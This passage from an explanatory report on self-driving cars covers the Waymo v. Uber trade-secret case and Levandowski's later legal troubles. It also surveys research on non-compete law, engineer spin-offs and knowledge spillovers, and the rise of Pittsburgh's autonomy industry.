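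Waymo did worse on its patent claims. It relied on two patents for a design in which the laser beams leave and return through the same lens. Its expert had predicted from the misdirected drawings and the Nevada document that Uber's lidar would work that way. But Fuji has no shared lens, and Alsup wrote that the expert was "flat-out wrong". Waymo then turned to Spider, an earlier Uber design, but Uber had abandoned it in October 2016 without building a working prototype, so the court had nothing to stop.

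### What he ordered

Uber had warned in a filing that an injunction would "stifle the talent and ingenuity" behind the industry and risk delaying the technology (quoted in Fortune, 2017). Alsup largely avoided that danger. He ordered Uber to keep Levandowski away from all lidar work, to do everything in its power to get the files returned by 31 May, and to account under oath for everyone who had seen or heard any part of them. Uber also had to list every conversation in which Levandowski had mentioned lidar to its staff or suppliers, and let Waymo's lawyers and an expert inspect its lidar work.

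The judge refused to bar Uber from using any of the 121 trade secrets Waymo claimed, including the two he found suspicious, because the hardship to Uber would have been out of proportion to what Waymo had shown. He also counted Waymo's exaggerated claims against it. Uber's engineers could therefore continue their work.

Uber fired Levandowski later that month, partly for refusing to cooperate with its internal investigation. In July Waymo dropped three of its four patent claims after Alsup asked both sides to narrow the case, according to a timeline in Fortune (2018). Only eight of the 121 secrets reached the jury. No jury could have heard arguments about all of them, so the other 113 may still have had value.

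### The trial and Uber's defence

The trial began on 5 February 2018, with Waymo seeking $1.8 billion. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Theft, trade secrets, a strange request for a private room* (2018), Waymo's lawyer, Charles Verhoeven, compared Uber to Rosie Ruiz, who appeared to win the 1980 Boston Marathon by taking the subway for part of the course.

Uber replied that it had bought talent, not technology. Its lawyer, Bill Carmody, likened Levandowski's move to the basketball star Kevin Durant joining the Golden State Warriors. He denied any conspiracy and said that all Uber had to show for hiring Levandowski was the lawsuit, according to BuzzFeed News' *Waymo's Trial Against Uber Kicks Off With Accusations Of Cheating*. Uber also argued that the eight alleged trade secrets were not secret, describing them as know-how that engineers had built up over their careers, BNN Bloomberg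 (2018) reported.

Travis Kalanick, by then no longer chief executive, testified on the second and third days. Asked to what extent Uber had hired Levandowski for trade secrets, he answered, "To no extent at all." But the Los Angeles Times' *Kalanick tells court he 'wasn't aware' of Uber report* reports that the indemnity covered "bad acts" at Google, including trade-secret theft, and that Kalanick admitted he had never seen such a clause in another agreement. The investigation that Uber commissioned before the purchase recorded Levandowski's admission that he had possessed Google's information on disks. Kalanick said he had not read the report or known about it. According to notes from a meeting, he had also given an instruction to find and use "cheat codes", which he explained as elegant solutions to problems.

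The indemnity alone doesn't prove that Uber wanted the files. A firm hiring a star from a rich competitor might expect a lawsuit even if he had done nothing wrong, and the star might refuse to move without protection. The forensic report is stronger evidence, because it gave Uber a specific warning before the deal closed. Still, it seems most likely that Uber wanted Levandowski mostly for his skill and didn't care what else he had with him, given that Uber's John Bares thought Otto's lasers were of little use.

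### The settlement

The companies settled on the fifth day of the trial, before the jury reached a verdict. Uber gave Waymo 0.34% of its shares, worth $244.8 million at a valuation of $72 billion, and promised not to use Waymo's confidential information in its hardware or software. Korosec (2018), in *Uber Settles Trade Secrets Lawsuit With Alphabet's Waymo Unit*, noted that including software was a surprise, because the lawsuit had been only about hardware.

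Uber's new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, said he did not believe any trade secrets had reached Uber, but conceded that Waymo employees might have left with files. The settlement required no specific admission of guilt, and *Uber's Waymo Settlement Seen as a Win for New CEO* (Morris, 2018) reported that observers considered it close to the best result Uber could have hoped for. Uber paid about 14% of what Waymo had asked for. It had reportedly rejected a proposal for $500 million in shares earlier the same week, according to ITPro's *Uber vs Waymo*.

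Under the settlement, the two companies jointly hired an independent expert to check Uber's code. In November 2019 Uber told investors that the expert had made final "adverse findings" about certain functions, and that Uber would probably have to pay for a licence or redesign them. The filing, quoted in Silicon UK's *Uber Still Using Waymo Technology*, also warned that Uber's self-driving technology could be delayed. Dave (2019) reported in *Uber faces costly choices after expert finds it uses Waymo self-driving tech* that it was unclear how soon Uber had to choose.

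This is better evidence that knowledge moved from Waymo to Uber than anything Alsup had in 2017, since both sides had chosen the expert. It undermines Khosrowshahi's assurance of the year before, though it does not show that the code came from Levandowski's files, because other former Waymo engineers worked at Uber too. Khosrowshahi had by then also changed his tone about Levandowski. *Uber CEO Says It 'Sure Looked Like' Levandowski Took Google's Files* (Newcomer and Chang, 2019) quotes him as saying that "it sure looked like" Levandowski had taken Google's information.

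### What happened to Levandowski

Google had begun a separate arbitration case against Levandowski in October 2016, four months before Waymo sued Uber. In December 2019 the arbitrators found that he and Lior Ron had competed unfairly and broken their contracts and duty of loyalty by starting a rival company with Google's technology and employees. Ron settled for $9.7 million, Dave reported. Levandowski contested the ruling, and on 4 March 2020 a court ordered him to pay about $179 million, roughly one and a half times his $120 million bonus. He filed for bankruptcy the same day.

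California law let Levandowski leave Google and compete with it, but he still owed the company loyalty while he worked there. In its case against him, Google also didn't have to prove that Uber's lidar contained its designs, the question that had made Waymo v. Uber so difficult.

Levandowski argued that Uber's indemnity obliged it to pay the $179 million, and Uber accused him of fraud. They settled with Google in February 2022, and no one admitted liability. Uber agreed to pay Google an undisclosed sum, which The Star's *Uber settles Waymo litigation in saga that Drew in Thiel, Trump* (2022) describes as a "substantial portion" of the $120 million that Google had clawed back from him. Uber also paid Levandowski $2 million, which he could use only to pay claims under his bankruptcy plan. He still owed Google between $25 million and $30 million, most of it to come from selling his assets. A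 judge approved the plan that April, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Uber Engineer Wins Approval of Bankruptcy Plan, Google Deal* (2022). In January 2025 the same judge ruled that Uber's payment to Google counted as Levandowski's taxable income because it had paid off his debt, according to Bloomberg Law's *Uber Payment in Engineer Bankruptcy Carries Tax Bill, Judge Says* (2025).

The criminal case began when Alsup referred the matter to federal prosecutors in May 2017. A grand jury indicted Levandowski on 33 counts in August 2019 (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, *Former Uber Self-Driving Car Executive Indicted For Alleged Theft Of Trade Secrets*, 2019). He pleaded guilty to one, which concerned an internal progress report, "Chauffeur TL weekly updates", rather than a lidar design. He admitted downloading the report to benefit himself and Uber, and accepted that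 the theft had cost Google up to $1.5 million.

In August 2020 Alsup sentenced Levandowski to 18 months in prison, a $95,000 fine and about $756,000 in restitution. Alsup called the offense "the biggest trade secret crime I have ever seen", according to *Former Uber Executive Sentenced To 18 Months In Jail* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California). Levandowski did not have to report to prison immediately because of the pandemic, and Donald Trump pardoned him in January 2021, before he had served any of the sentence. The investor Peter Thiel was among those who supported the pardon. The White House statement, reprinted in Engadget's *Donald Trump pardons ex-Waymo, Uber engineer Anthony Levandowski*, noted that Alsup had also called him a "brilliant, groundbreaking engineer".

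Levandowski later ran Pronto, which automates vehicles for mining and heavy industry. Kalanick's new company, Atoms, bought Pronto in March 2026 and raised $1.7 billion in July from investors including Uber (Dina, 2026, *Kalanick raises $1.7B for Atoms, and Uber invests too*). In September the Financial Times reported, citing people familiar with the plans, that Levandowski was leading Atoms' development of robotaxi technology and that the company had held early talks about offering it through Uber. Popa (2026), in *Uber put $100m into Kalanick's Atoms, which hired Levandowski*, summarises that report and puts Uber's investment at $100 million.

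Atoms denies this. It calls itself an industrial software company and says it has "no plans to enter the saturated robotaxi market". It also says that Uber may use its technology for ride-hailing if that proves helpful, so perhaps it plans to supply the technology without running a service. The Financial Times put Uber's total cost from the Levandowski litigation at close to $350 million. If that includes the shares Uber gave Waymo, Uber spent about $105 million on everything else. *Travis Kalanick is back* (Roberts, 2026) quotes a recent video in which Kalanick defended "every decision I made at Uber".

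### Whether free movement helps innovation

Waymo v. Uber is one dispute between two unusually rich companies. Economists and legal scholars have studied larger groups of workers to see what happens when the law lets people move between employers.

Gilson (1999), in *The Legal Infrastructure of High Technology Industrial Districts*, argued that California's refusal to enforce non-compete clauses helped Silicon Valley overtake the cluster of technology firms around Boston. Every firm would like to keep its own engineers while hiring everyone else's, so few will give up non-compete clauses voluntarily. California's rule prevents all of them from enforcing the clauses, and engineers spread knowledge as they move between firms. AnnaLee Saxenian had earlier emphasised the Valley's more open culture, which Gilson thought had developed partly because of the law.

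*Job-Hopping in Silicon Valley* (Fallick, Fleischman and Rebitzer, 2006) tested part of this with a monthly household survey from 1994 to 2001 that recorded whether people still had the same employer. Among college-educated men in the computer industry, about 2.4% changed employers in an average month, and living in Silicon Valley raised the rate by about 0.8 percentage points. Computer clusters elsewhere in California had similar rates to the Valley's, which favours Gilson's legal explanation over one based on local culture. But Californians in other industries didn't change jobs unusually often, so the law can't be the whole reason.

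Because states differ in many ways besides their employment law, a change of law within one state gives better evidence than a comparison between states. In 1985 Michigan's legislature repealed an eighty-year-old ban on non-compete clauses as part of a wider antitrust reform, apparently without meaning to. *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment* (Marx, Strumsky and Fleming, 2009) used patent records to track inventors' moves between employers. It compared Michigan with states that still did not enforce the clauses, and allowed for changes in the car industry. Inventors' mobility in Michigan fell by about 8% relative to the other states, and by roughly twice as much for specialists in narrow technical fields. Lidar designers are specialists of this kind, since almost any firm that wants their skills competes with their employer.

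*Innovation and the Enforceability of Noncompete Agreements* (Johnson, Lipsitz and Pei, 2023) examines how every change in state enforcement law between 1991 and 2014 affected innovation, which doesn't necessarily fall when fewer people change jobs. After an average-sized tightening of the law, a state produced 16 to 19% fewer patents over the next ten years than it otherwise would have. The decline was even larger when patents were weighted by quality, which suggests that firms weren't just patenting less because they no longer needed patents to guard against departing staff. Of these studies, this one is the most relevant to the pace of technology, though it covers all industries and measures innovation only by patents.

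Lawsuits can restrict the flow of knowledge even where people move freely between employers. When an inventor changes jobs, her new employer's patents usually begin to cite her old employer's more often, a sign that the new employer is building on what she knew. *Reputations for Toughness in Patent Enforcement* (Agarwal, Ganco and Ziedonis, 2009) found that among American semiconductor firms, this effect was significantly weaker if the old employer had a record of suing over patents, particularly when the inventor had joined a young company. Waymo's lawsuit could have made other firms cautious in the same way, including firms whose recruits had taken nothing, but nobody has measured whether it did.

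### The case for protection

Companies may spend less on research if they expect its results to leave with their staff. Suppose a new sensor costs 10 to develop, and will earn 16 if no competitor has it but only 8 if one does. If q is the probability that a departing engineer takes the design to a competitor, the company expects to earn 16 − 8q, which is more than the sensor costs only if q is below 75%. At 90%, the company expects to earn 8.8, so it doesn't develop the sensor and its competitors don't get it either.

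At 50% the firm expects 12 and still goes ahead. Preventing the engineer from leaving would then raise the firm's profit but would not produce a new sensor, and the public would lose any benefit of having two suppliers. Restrictions encourage invention only when firms would otherwise abandon the project.

There is evidence for such an effect. Jeffers (2024), in *The Impact of Restricting Labor Mobility on Corporate Investment and Entrepreneurship*, combined LinkedIn employment histories with changes in state law. Stricter enforcement of noncompetes increased investment by established firms in knowledge-intensive industries but reduced the number of new firms. Starr (2019), in *Consider This*, found that workers in states with average enforcement received about 14% more training than workers in states with none, and earned about 4% less. Barnett and Sichelman (2020), in *The Case for Noncompetes*,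 also doubt Gilson's history, arguing that Boston's firms declined mostly because they had bet on minicomputers, which customers stopped buying.

Google's car project is evidence against the claim that companies need non-compete clauses to invest in research. Google began the project in California in 2009, knowing that it could not stop engineers from joining competitors, and Alphabet kept investing in Waymo after many of them had done so. But few companies have an advertising business that can pay for years of research, and a startup might have been more easily discouraged. Google could also rely on trade-secret law. The cost of the case to Uber suggests that this law gave real protection against copying files, while leaving engineers free to change jobs.

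Together, the studies support California's approach. Johnson and his colleagues found that stricter enforcement reduced innovation. They measured the net effect on patents, which includes any loss from research that firms abandoned because their staff could leave. The loss of startups that Jeffers found would have been especially damaging in self-driving cars, where new firms did much of the hiring.

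### Non-compete law in 2026

The United States nearly adopted a rule like California's nationwide. In 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) issued a ban on nearly all non-compete clauses, but a federal judge in Texas struck it down before it took effect. On 5 September 2025 the commission voted three to one to stop defending the ban, according to MLex's *US FTC withdraws defense of noncompete rule in 3-1 vote* (2025). Ferguson and Holyoak (2025) objected in *Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson* that the ban would have cancelled thirty million existing contracts and overridden the laws of all fifty states.

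The FTC has dropped its nationwide ban on non-compete clauses and now challenges individual employers. The day before it dropped the ban, it announced a settlement with Gateway Services, a pet cremation company it had accused of imposing non-competes on nearly all its workers, including hourly workers (Hughes Hubbard, *FTC Abandons Nationwide Noncompete Ban and Reverts to Targeted Enforcement*).

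State law therefore still decides most cases, so an engineer's freedom to join a competitor depends heavily on where she works. The states are moving in different directions. Law360's *States Curb Healthcare Noncompetes After FTC Ban Fails* reports that many have passed new limits on noncompetes for healthcare workers. Florida, however, has since 2025 allowed employers to hold some highly paid staff to noncompetes for up to four years.

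Two bills in Congress would change this to different degrees. The Workforce Mobility Act would restrict non-compete clauses except in certain cases, according to Congressman Scott Peters' *Peters, Kean Reintroduce Legislation to Limit Noncompete Agreements, Boost Innovation and Productivity* (2026). Ro Khanna, a Democrat, and Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican, introduced a narrower bill in October 2026, and it has gone to a House committee, according to EconoTimes' *Khanna Introduces Bill to Restrict Noncompetes for Lower-Income Workers* (2026). It would protect people earning less than $100,000 a year (McGreevy, *GOP firebrand Luna joins California Democrat Khanna in surprising push*, 2026). The average self-driving engineer was already earning more than that in 2016, at $138,000.

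## Spin-offs and the spread of knowledge between firms

Many of the best-known self-driving engineers changed employers more than once, and several of these moves produced spin-offs, new companies founded by people who had left an existing firm or laboratory in the same field. Bryan Salesky went from NREC to Google, left to co-found Argo AI, and started another company after Argo closed. Each time, he could legally take everything he had learned except trade secrets, so his later companies could benefit from lessons Google had paid for. Economists call this a knowledge spillover.

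### The family tree

| Company | Founders and where they came from | Founded | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber ATG | Uber, with John Bares and about 40 people from NREC | 2015 | Uber sold it to Aurora in December 2020 |
| Otto | Anthony Levandowski, Lior Ron, Don Burnette and Claire Delaunay (Google) | January 2016 | Uber bought it in August 2016 and gave up on trucks in 2018 |
| Nuro | Dave Ferguson and Jiajun Zhu (Google) | 2016 | Makes driving software for a robotaxi project with Uber and the carmaker Lucid |
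| Argo AI | Bryan Salesky (Google) and Peter Rander (Uber), both earlier at NREC | 2016 | Closed in October 2022 |
| Aurora | Chris Urmson (Google), Sterling Anderson (Tesla) and Drew Bagnell (Uber) | Early 2017 | Runs driverless trucks in the southern United States |
| Kodiak | Don Burnette (Google, Otto and Uber) and Paz Eshel, an investor | 2018 | Has driverless trucks at a customer's sites and plans to use them on highways |
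| Waabi | Raquel Urtasun (Uber ATG) | 2021 | Develops self-driving trucks and, with Uber, robotaxis |
| Latitude AI | Ford, with former Argo staff | 2023 | Develops hands-free driving for Ford |
| Stack AV | Bryan Salesky, Peter Rander and Brett Browning (Argo AI) | 2023 | Set out to build self-driving trucks |

Aurora brought together people from Google and Uber, the two main sources of these spin-offs. Urmson came from Google and Bagnell from Uber's Pittsburgh unit, and in 2020 Aurora bought the rest of that unit. In early 2015 Urmson had complained that Google would not let him hire people who were then going to Uber, probably the NREC engineers. Any of them who stayed at Uber until the sale could have ended up working for him at Aurora.

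Otto's founders soon went separate ways. One of them, Burnette, was among the Otto employees whom Uber had investigated before it bought the company, according to Stroz Friedberg's *Stroz Report* (2017). He left Uber to start Kodiak, which continued Otto's plan for self-driving trucks. By late 2025 one customer, Atlas Energy Solutions, had ten of Kodiak's driverless trucks, Heavy Duty Trucking reported. In September 2026 Burnette planned to start driverless highway deliveries by the end of the year (Hays, 2026, *Kodiak ready to 'pull the driver' and launch unsupervised driverless trucks*).

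Argo, which Ford had funded to develop cars that drive themselves, had more than 2,000 employees when it closed. Ford hired about 550 of them for Latitude AI, which it set up to develop driver-assistance systems. Latitude's next product will let drivers take their hands off the wheel on suitable highways in a pickup priced from $28,350, due in 2027. Latitude could not simply reuse what Argo had built. In *The price is really the point* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Peter Carr, Latitude's chief technology officer, says the team rethought the sensors from scratch because the system had to be cheap enough for every truck.

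### Why insiders leave to found rivals

In *Disagreements and Intra-industry Spinoffs* (2009), the economists Steven Klepper and Peter Thompson report that more than a fifth of new firms in many innovative industries are spin-offs, and that these consistently outperform other startups. Successful companies produce more spin-offs than unsuccessful ones. Companies also produce more when another company buys them or a new chief executive arrives from outside.

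Economists had already proposed several explanations for spin-offs. An employee who discovers something may hide it from her employer because she doubts the firm will reward her. The firm may also know about the idea but reject it, perhaps because it would compete with an existing product. Or she may learn how to run a company in the industry and leave to start her own. Google's generous bonus plan addressed the concern about rewards, but senior people still left.

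Klepper and Thompson, who thought these theories were incomplete, studied the origins of leading spin-offs in cars, semiconductors and lasers. They found that many founders had lost an argument about strategy at their old firms. In 1906 the sales manager and the chief engineer of Olds Motor Works, one of the first successful American carmakers, proposed a new four-cylinder car. The owners withdrew their support at the last minute, so the two men left and started a company with another carmaker's backing. Fairchild Semiconductor, an early leader in Silicon Valley, produced 24 spin-offs, including the chipmaker AMD, which Jerry Sanders founded in 1969 after clashing with a new boss hired from Motorola.

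Their model represents a firm's strategy as a number x and the best possible strategy as another number, θ, which nobody knows. The value of the firm is

v = A − (x − θ)²

where A is what it would be worth with the perfect strategy. Each manager forms her own estimate of θ from what she sees, and the firm adopts a weighted average of everyone's estimates. If she thinks that this average is wrong by Δ, she expects the mistake to cost the firm Δ². She leaves once Δ² is at least k, the cost of starting a company.

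Suppose that k, the cost of starting a company, is 40, and that one engineer thinks the best strategy is 10 while all her colleagues think it is 0. If her opinion has half the weight, the firm chooses 5. She sees a loss of 5², or 25, which is less than k, so she stays. If a new chief executive then cuts her weight to a fifth, the firm chooses 2 and the loss she sees rises to 64, so she leaves, although nobody has changed their mind. She would also leave, even with half the weight, if eager investors lowered k to 20.

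Managers who share their evidence honestly, and know how reliable each other's evidence is, should come to agree, so a lasting disagreement is harder to explain. Klepper and Thompson therefore assume that in some firms one manager is better informed than the rest, but her colleagues can't tell. She rightly gives her own opinion more weight than they do, since they treat it like anyone else's. Klepper and Thompson acknowledge that this assumption makes it almost inevitable that spin-offs in the model do well. In earlier work they assumed that everyone was overconfident, which also makes disagreements last but doesn't imply that the person who leaves is better informed.

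### "Chauffeur is broken"

In January 2016 Levandowski bypassed his boss, John Krafcik, and emailed Larry Page. "Chauffeur is broken," he wrote, according to Jeong's report from the trial. He thought the project was inventing things that "are not needed", and wrote, "We don't need redundant brakes & steering, or a fancy new car". He urged Google to deploy its first 1,000 cars as soon as possible to improve the software faster. He also complained that Krafcik was too focused on a deal with Ford, Transport Topics reported. Levandowski offered to start a separate self-driving project inside Google, but Google turned him down, and he left later that month.

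This looks very much like one of Klepper and Thompson's cases. Krafcik had joined from outside the company only four months earlier, and a leading engineer was objecting to his strategy, much as Sanders had clashed with his new boss at Fairchild.

Krafcik's appointment cannot have been what first made Levandowski think of leaving, because he had told a colleague in the summer of 2015, before Krafcik arrived, that Uber would be interested in buying the lidar team. The Justice Department's indictment alleged that he began downloading internal documents to his own laptop in about October. In November the Google executive Astro Teller warned Krafcik that Page was worried about losing Levandowski to a rival. Levandowski may have largely made up his mind before he wrote to Page. He had also just received the first part of his bonus, which made it much easier to pay for a company of his own.

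Levandowski was also probably not the better-informed manager that the model describes. He may have been right that software was holding Google back, but he was probably wrong about redundancy, because a car with nobody ready to take over needs a second way to brake and steer in case the first fails. The version of the theory with overconfident managers fits him better.

In a February 2015 email to Google's founders, Urmson wrote that the project was now "playing to minimize downside", and that Google had to choose between being "the headline or the footnote" in the history of transportation. He stayed for another eighteen months. *The Long Haul*, an admiring account of Aurora, quotes him as saying that he had "lost confidence" in Google's ability to do it. Founders tend to remember their reasons for leaving in a flattering way, but the private email supports his account. He and his co-founders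 then chose a narrower strategy for Aurora, developing only the driving technology and working with many other companies in the industry.

Uber may have had the same trouble with an outside boss. In August 2016 it put Levandowski in charge of the Pittsburgh engineers. Their leader, John Bares, said Levandowski's attempts to manage them disrupted their work. By early 2017 Rander and Bagnell had both left to found competitors. The timing suggests that Levandowski's appointment may have contributed to their leaving, but investors were also offering people like them a lot of money that winter, which would have lowered k for everyone.

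Some employees leave because they want to continue with an old idea rather than try a new one. Thompson and Chen (2011), in *Disagreements, employee spinoffs and the choice of technology*, point out that many spin-offs began when a parent company was abandoning a technology and some of its managers still believed in it. Stack AV partly fits this description. Ford had given up on Argo's driverless cars, and Argo's leaders kept working on driverless vehicles, but they switched to trucks. (A Danish study that Klepper and Thompson cite found that spin-offs survive longer than other new firms if they start for positive reasons, which excludes those whose parent was closing. Stack AV therefore can't count on the usual advantage.)

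### How a job move spreads knowledge

In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962), Kenneth Arrow explained why information is hard to own. A buyer can't judge what information is worth until she has seen it, and then she no longer needs to pay for it. Arrow doubted that any legal protection could make information fully ownable, and he mentioned people changing jobs as one way it spreads. Suppose Google had tried to sell Uber a list of the perception methods that had failed in its tests. Uber could not have put a price on the list without reading it, but it could have hired an engineer who remembered most of it and judged her by her record.

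Ariel Pakes and Shmuel Nitzan argued in 1983 that a firm need not lose when an engineer takes what she learned from its tests to a rival, because it can set her pay in anticipation of her leaving. Suppose an engineer could earn $200,000 a year anywhere, but a year on one leading project would teach her so much that a rival would then pay her $320,000. If the project pays her $80,000 in the first year and she then leaves, she earns $400,000 over two years, the same as she would have earned without the training. She has in effect paid $120,000 for that training, which reduces her employer's loss when she leaves.

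Their argument also suggests that engineers are more likely to leave to start a company in a different market than to compete directly with their employer. Suppose a firm earns 100 without a competitor. If an engineer leaves to compete with it directly, each earns 40. The firm would lose 60 and she would gain only 40, so the firm can afford to pay her enough to stay. If she could earn the same 40 in a different market, the firm might still earn 95 after she left. It would then pay no more than 5 to keep her, so she would leave.

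Several of Google's former engineers at first chose different markets from Google, which was working on passenger cars. Nuro began with small delivery vehicles and Otto with trucks. But Uber bought Otto within months, and Google's leaders seem to have feared competition of this kind from the start. The day after Levandowski left, a human resources executive wrote that Page was "worried he's going to start something competitive".

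The model's account of wages is less convincing for self-driving cars. Google paid its engineers more than the ordinary rate while they were learning, and still lost some of them. NREC's engineers earned far less than Uber later offered them, which seems closer to the model. But someone who joined NREC in 1997 could hardly have accepted a lower salary in expectation of a bidding war in 2015. If people can't predict what their knowledge will be worth, their pay can't reflect it, and the employer that trained them bears more of the loss.

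### Measured gains from hiring

Andrey Stoyanov and Nikolay Zubanov (2012), in *Productivity Spillovers across Firms through Worker Mobility*, used Danish records that link workers to their employers. They found that manufacturing firms became more productive in the year after they hired people from more productive firms. The average firm's gain was equivalent to about 0.35% a year. The gain lasted several years and was larger when the recruits were better educated or more skilled, or had spent longer in their previous jobs.

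A firm that is already improving may attract people from better companies more easily, so some of this gain might have occurred anyway. The study used statistical controls to reduce that problem but could not assign workers to firms at random. The figure also averages over thousands of ordinary hires. A few people from Google could have mattered far more to a new self-driving team than a typical recruit matters to a Danish factory, because the team had little experience of its own.

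Knowledge can also spread between people who work near each other, even if none of them changes jobs. In *The Effect of High-Tech Clusters on the Productivity of Top Inventors*, Enrico Moretti (2021) found that American inventors produced more patents after moving to cities with more inventors in their field. He estimates that doubling the size of a cluster raises an inventor's output by about 5%. Moretti also studied Rochester, New York, where the photography company Kodak declined after digital cameras arrived. Inventors there who had never worked for Kodak became about a fifth less productive than comparable inventors elsewhere.

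Neither study covers self-driving cars, where this kind of measurement is difficult. Patents leave out much of the software, which firms keep secret. Career histories like those in the family tree show who moved where, but not whether anyone's car drove better as a result. The clearest direct evidence of a transfer is the independent expert's adverse findings about Uber's software in 2019, after the lawsuit with Waymo, but those concerned knowledge that Uber had no right to use. Knowledge that engineers passed on legally, such as which methods to avoid, is much harder to trace.

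### What Pittsburgh gained and lost

Klepper (2007), in *Disagreements, spinoffs, and the evolution of Detroit*, used the theory of disagreements to explain how Detroit became the centre of the American car industry. He examined every company that entered the industry between 1895 and 1966, and attributed its concentration around the city to four early firms and the companies their employees founded. Founders tend to start companies near home, where they know whom to hire. Pittsburgh is a good place to look for the same process, because Uber ATG, Argo and Aurora all grew there, partly from people who had worked at NREC.

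Before Uber came to Pittsburgh, the city's experts were mostly at the university. NREC had about 150 staff, Carnegie Robotics was a small company next to it, and Google had an office of several hundred people, few of whom are likely to have worked on cars. According to Technical.ly's summary of TEConomy Partners' *Forefront* (2021), by 2021 the city had 71 companies or divisions working on autonomous machines, with at least 6,300 jobs. Nearly 15,000 jobs depended on the industry, which had an economic output of $2.9 billion.

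The 6,300 jobs are 42 times NREC's staff in 2014, but this comparison exaggerates the growth. The consultants counted jobs related to every kind of autonomous machine, including jobs at companies that already existed in 2014. They also had some reason to count generously, because they were advising a client on how to secure Pittsburgh's "break-out position". Even so, they ranked the city behind Detroit and Ann Arbor for its concentration of leading self-driving firms.

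Investors also became much more interested in Pittsburgh. RAND's *Pittsburgh Science and Technology Sector Is Large, but Faces Challenges* (2023) reports that investors put more than $10 billion into the city's technology companies over a decade, over a third of it in 2021. The total covers all technology, not just self-driving vehicles, and 2021 was an exceptional year for startups everywhere.

Both counts predate the worst of the losses, though Aurora's purchase of Uber ATG had already eliminated some jobs. Erickson, who advocates closer ties between the city's self-driving firms, told Keystone Edge, "I hate to say it, but there were jobs lost in that consolidation", and wanted a local industry large enough that "people have a place to go". Argo closed the next year. Locomation, a Pittsburgh truck startup, closed in 2023 after testing only a couple of trucks in the region, according to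 the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2023).

The companies that remained mostly moved from cars to trucks. In 2021 Aurora still planned to put self-driving Toyota minivans on ride-hailing networks, according to a profile by JETRO, Japan's trade-promotion agency. By 2023 self-driving cars had become a rare sight on Pittsburgh's streets, as companies and investors turned to trucks on highways, where traffic is more predictable (Ritenbaugh 2023). It was unclear how much of the engineers' knowledge still applied. Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon engineer, told the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette that "for a while, the claim was that software could be shared" between cars and trucks, and that people disagreed about whether progress in one would help the other.

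In late 2025 Aurora had a stock-market value of nearly $10 billion (Troy (2025)), although its trucks were carrying freight in Texas rather than Pennsylvania. Latitude has its headquarters in Pittsburgh and engineering centres in Michigan and California. Waymo also began driving in Pittsburgh, and said that several of its former staff had belonged to Carnegie Mellon's winning team in 2007 (Waymo). In September 2026 it still had no state permission to operate without a person behind the wheel, according to WPXI's *Waymo’s autonomous vehicles now making their way around Pittsburgh* (2026). In a sign of weakness, the Pittsburgh Technology Council absorbed the city's robotics association in December 2026, after the association's federal funding ended and its leader left (Crow (2026), in *Pittsburgh Technology Council absorbs the Pittsburgh Robotics Network*).

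Le Goues argued in 2015 that Uber's raid on NREC had helped Pittsburgh, because decades of public spending on research had turned into jobs in a city that might have collapsed along with its steel industry. An Uber driver told her that the project was great for Pittsburgh, although it aimed to eliminate his job. The later history mostly supports her. Uber sold its unit, but two of the people who had left it helped to found Argo and Aurora, and Argo's closure led to Stack AV and Latitude. The city has kept more of its experts than it would have if Uber had moved them all to San Francisco.

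Pittsburgh may not have needed Uber to hire them, since Google was already expanding there and Urmson and Salesky had their own ties to the city. The jobs depended heavily on decisions that Uber and Ford made elsewhere. If Moretti's findings from Rochester apply, the closures may have hurt engineers at surviving firms, because they had fewer people nearby to learn from.

### Whether many firms repeated the same work

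Each spin-off had to build its own maps, perception software and planner, often much like the ones its founders had left behind. According to CSIS's *Bridging the Divide*, thirty of the largest developers had invested $16 billion in fully autonomous driving by February 2020, an average of about $530 million each. Much of that money must have paid for work that others had already done and kept secret.

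Some duplicated work is worthwhile when nobody knows which approach will succeed. Suppose each firm has an independent 10% chance of success. The chance that at least one of n firms succeeds is then 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which is 10% with one firm, 41% with five, 65% with ten and 96% with thirty. The first few additional firms raise the chance substantially, but the thirtieth adds less than half a percentage point.

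However, the spin-offs' chances of success were not really independent, because their founders had learned from the same few teams and were likely to share methods and mistakes. Thirty firms that rely on the same flawed idea are little more likely to succeed than one. A spin-off is most useful when its founders left because they disagreed about something important. Otto failed, but its work on trucks was useful in this way because it tested a market that Google was not then pursuing.

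Spreading scarce experts over many firms may also weaken all of them. If thirty small teams each had a 3% chance of success, the probability that at least one succeeded would be 60%. If the same people formed five larger teams with a 30% chance each, it would be 83%. These numbers are invented and rest on the assumption that a team six times the size is ten times as likely to succeed. But research on inventors who lose their collaborators suggests that splitting up experienced teams is harmful. Aurora's purchase of Uber ATG reunited some of the scattered Pittsburgh engineers.

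Klepper and Thompson would accept much of this waste. They argue that established firms often misjudge new ideas, and that spin-offs let others try them. They also suggest that it might be wise to limit how far firms can use non-compete clauses and trade-secret law to suppress spin-offs. Their theory leaves out the possibility that spin-offs make parent firms less willing to invest, so it can't settle how far such limits should go. For self-driving cars, though, stopping engineers from changing firms would probably have led to more repeated work. Carmakers and startups wanted to build these vehicles whether or not they could hire from Google, and without its former engineers they would have had to discover many of the same failures for themselves.

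## What universities and open research lost and gained

When a roboticist moves from a university to a company, students may lose a teacher, and other researchers may stop seeing her results. After Uber hired staff from NREC in 2015, roboticists disagreed about whether such moves would hold their field back.

### The argument among roboticists

William "Red" Whittaker of Carnegie Mellon told Popular Science that leading researchers were discussing among themselves "the threat of a research drought". Rich Mahoney, who directed robotics at the research institute SRI International, complained that hundreds of talented roboticists in Silicon Valley took no part in the robotics community. He asked who would be the Bill Gates or Steve Jobs of robotics if large companies kept hiring people in groups. He said a company with the right product could do something special with such a team, but otherwise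 it was just taking those people out of the market.

Sebastian Thrun, who had gone from Stanford to Google, called the hiring "a sign of confidence, that the age of robotics has begun". He thought papers were not enough, because somebody had to build and sell the products. Vijay Kumar, a roboticist at the University of Pennsylvania, said that if people were leaving industry for universities instead, "we're in the wrong field". Qualcomm had just bought a drone startup that came out of his laboratory for what he called "an ungodly amount of money". He expected commercial interest to persuade more people that finished products depend on basic research. Boris Sofman, a Carnegie Mellon graduate who founded the toy-car company Anki, pointed out that professors spend about half their time writing grant proposals.

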